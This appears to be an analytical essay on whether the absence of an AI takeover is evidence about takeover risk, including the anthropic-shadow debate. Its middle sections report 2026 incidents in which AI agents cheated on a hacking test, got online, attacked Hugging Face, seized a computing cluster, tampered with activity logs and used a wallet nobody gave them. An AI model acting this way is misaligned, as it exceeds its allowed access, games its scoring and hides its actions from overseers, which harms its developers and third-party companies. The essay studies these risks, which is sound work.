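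Suppose AI's ability doubles every four months. One person thinks a takeover becomes possible at eight times today's level, and another thinks it takes a thousand times. The first expects the danger to begin in a year, and the second in a little over three. Both were certain that no takeover would happen before now, so its absence doesn't favor either view over the other (the likelihood ratio is 1). It counts only against someone who thought that AI had already passed the threshold and had the other three factors too.

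This also means that the absence of a takeover can't show how close the threshold is. Anyone who says that a takeover could come next year, or that it is a century away, needs other evidence.

Such evidence can exist even where there is a sharp threshold. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. The team counted neutrons as the pile grew, and from those counts it correctly predicted the layer at which a chain reaction would sustain itself. It could not have predicted this just from the lack of a self-sustaining reaction after 40 layers.

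### Should smaller attempts come first?

Many people doubt that a takeover would arrive without earlier signs of this kind. Power usually grows in steps. An AI or a group would first need money, access to computers and some willing helpers, and it could fail publicly at any step. Millions of copies of today's models are also at work, under all sorts of instructions, and they make mistakes. If some were inclined to seize power, we should expect a few to misjudge their chances and try too early.

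The number of failed takeover attempts to expect before a success depends on how well the AI judges its chances. If every attempt has a 10% chance of success, there will be nine failures on average before the first success. If the AI waits until its chance is 90%, the chance of a failure coming first is only 10%. A system capable enough to take over would presumably also be better at knowing when to wait, and might behave well in the meantime. So it is quite reasonable to expect early failures from the clumsy systems of 2026, but much less so from very capable ones.

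In practice this means that people should look at smaller incidents, and 2026 provided a lot of them.

### What happened at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It meant each agent to work alone and without the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. They got onto the internet and set up a message board to help one another. Then they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, hoping to find something that would fool the scoring program.

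About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and around 700 joined the attack, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. Hugging Face locked out the last of them on July 13. OpenAI's alarm didn't go off until July 19, after other agents had gained control of one of its computing clusters. The attack did no major damage, and it didn't help the agents, because OpenAI's scoring program never made the check they were trying to defeat.

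This is evidence about each of the four factors separately, even though it was not a takeover attempt. We can't get that evidence from the absence of a takeover.

The agents showed impressive hacking ability. They discovered previously unknown security flaws, combined them and divided up the work, though they also got in each other's way. Nothing they did tested whether they could hold on to power once people fought back.

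Most of what the agents did served to pass a test. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks that earlier training had probably rewarded cheating whenever the scoring program failed to notice it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). If so, ordinary training produced the motive without anyone building in a desire for power. More worryingly, some agents drifted away from their tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the incident with METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that agents often helped their "peers" or the "swarm" even when this didn't help with their own task (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 471*). Access and passwords are useful for almost any goal, so an agent may collect them without wanting to rule. But other agents noticed what was happening, called it unethical and refused to join.

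**Opportunity and safeguards.** OpenAI hadn't applied the protections it uses for its public products. It later found that with the instructions and software of the public version of ChatGPT, the models were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems in this test. It also says that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. Both results somewhat overstate how well the safeguards work, because OpenAI was testing its own safeguards after it knew what to look for. The safeguards also don't explain why the attack faded. Most of the agents, including the ones coordinating the others, stopped at the same moment on July 12, and nobody knows why.

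Cotra concluded that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route that starts with taking over the AI company, Platformer reports. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra added that this warning "might be the last one we get". The percentage is hard to interpret because nobody has a scale for the distance. The second half could take six months, or it could be far harder than the first, since controlling a company's computers doesn't give an AI control of soldiers or power stations. Cotra's judgment deserves weight because few outsiders have seen as much of the evidence, but it is still a judgment about where the threshold lies, which is what people disagree about.

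Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that merely misbehaves and a "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and acts to avoid human control. By that standard, the July agents misbehaved but were not rogue. They tampered with records of their activity to hide the cheating, but they kept running on computers that OpenAI could switch off.

### What a list of incidents leaves out

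By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents. According to Forlini, most had happened in May or June, and the company found or disclosed them only months later. In one, a model used a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it to pay for something it needed in a test. Its written reasoning included a question about whether this was allowed, followed by the conclusion that the money was "effectively abandoned". By September 26 OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about unwanted activity by its agents (TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026)).

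These numbers show that AI agents sometimes act against their developers' wishes, but they are a poor guide to how often, because an incident is counted only if someone finds it and publishes it. OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had taken over a German wiki until Reuters reported it (Fortune, 2026). METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, and 21 of them come from Anthropic's own reports on its models. This may be because Anthropic has published more than its rivals.

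The rates also vary widely. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies. The UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. The two organisations ran different tests with different barriers, so the gap doesn't show that the models differ.

Even a thorough investigation may miss things. The METR researchers used one of OpenAI's models to read thousands of pages of transcripts, and Platformer quotes them admitting they couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them.

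So the smaller signs we would expect on the gradual view have partly appeared. METR had expected something similar, predicting in a study from February and March 2026 that agents operating without permission would become considerably harder to stop in the following months (Vermes, in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*). Because agents have now broken rules, their good behaviour can no longer be used to argue that a takeover must be remote. But we should also expect agents to cheat on tests if a takeover is decades away, so the incidents only moderately raise the probability that the threshold is near.

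### If nobody would be left to notice

Some AI takeovers would kill everyone, so anyone who looks back at history will find that no such takeover has happened, however likely it was. This *observation selection effect* seems to make the absence of a deadly takeover worthless as evidence.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, made this argument about natural disasters. Suppose that in every million years there is a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption, and that humanity would have a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also be alive on the 500 planets without an eruption, so only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past, even though the real chance is 50%. The gap grows as the disaster becomes deadlier, and Ćirković and colleagues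 conclude that for events nobody could survive, people should put no confidence in estimates based on history.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out the evidence of our own existence. If eruptions were common and deadly, humanity would probably have died out long ago.

In the volcano example, people look back over 11 periods of a million years each and find exactly one eruption. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is 1/2 or 1/11. If humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption, its chance of getting through one period is 0.55 in the first case and 0.918 in the second. Raising these to the eleventh power gives the first row of the table.

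| What people know | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived all 11 periods | 0.0014 | 0.39 | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| There was one eruption, given that humanity survived | 0.39 | 0.099 | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.00054 | 0.039 | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, one eruption in 11 periods is evidence of a rate higher than 1/11. But the first row is much stronger evidence in the other direction. Together, the two rows favour the observed rate, just as one head in 11 tosses would favour a rate of 1/11 for a coin. Thomas regards the shadow argument as a case of base-rate neglect, which means updating on a new fact while forgetting how probable the claim was before it.

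Much of the appeal of the argument for the shadow comes from a comparison with fishing. Someone who uses a net with six-inch holes catches only large fish, and learns nothing from the catch about small ones. But the size of the holes is normally unrelated to which fish are in the pond, whereas humanity's survival depends heavily on how common deadly disasters are.

Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill could have found a dead planet but found a living one, so Jill can clearly conclude that deadly eruptions are rare. A person on Earth knows the same facts about Earth's history, and differs only in that they couldn't have found a dead planet. Thomas argues that what someone should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on what they might have had.

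One step remains controversial. On some theories, learning which person you are should make you favour worlds with fewer people, because you had a better chance of being that person there. This reasoning would raise the probability we should assign to a disaster that reduces the number of people who ever live. Thomas answers that nobody reasons about ordinary coins this way, and that our estimate of a coin's bias shouldn't depend on how many people will exist as a result of the toss. That seems right, although philosophers who study these puzzles are far from agreement.

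If Thomas is right, the absence of a deadly AI takeover counts as evidence in the usual way. Suppose someone gives equal weight to two claims, that AI has had a 20% chance of killing everyone in each of the past three years and that it has had no chance of doing so. If the first is true, the probability that we would still be here is 0.8³, or about 0.51. Our survival therefore lowers the probability of the first claim from 50% to 34%. Someone who accepted the anthropic shadow would leave it at 50%. Even on Thomas's view, the evidence counts against the four factors together, and three years is a short record. It gives no evidence about what would happen if AI passed a threshold it hasn't reached yet.

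The effect doesn't arise for takeovers that people survive. Ćirković and colleagues give the size of the bias as

(1 − P + P × Q) / Q

where P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance of surviving it. If everyone survives, Q is 1 and the formula gives exactly 1, which means no bias. With P at 50% and Q at 90%, it gives 1.06. A dictator with an obedient AI would want people to rule over, and an AI that took control of governments might have no reason to kill anyone. In either case billions of people would be alive to see it. They might fail to see it if the new rulers worked in secret, but then the evidence would be hidden from living observers, and an investigator could still find it.
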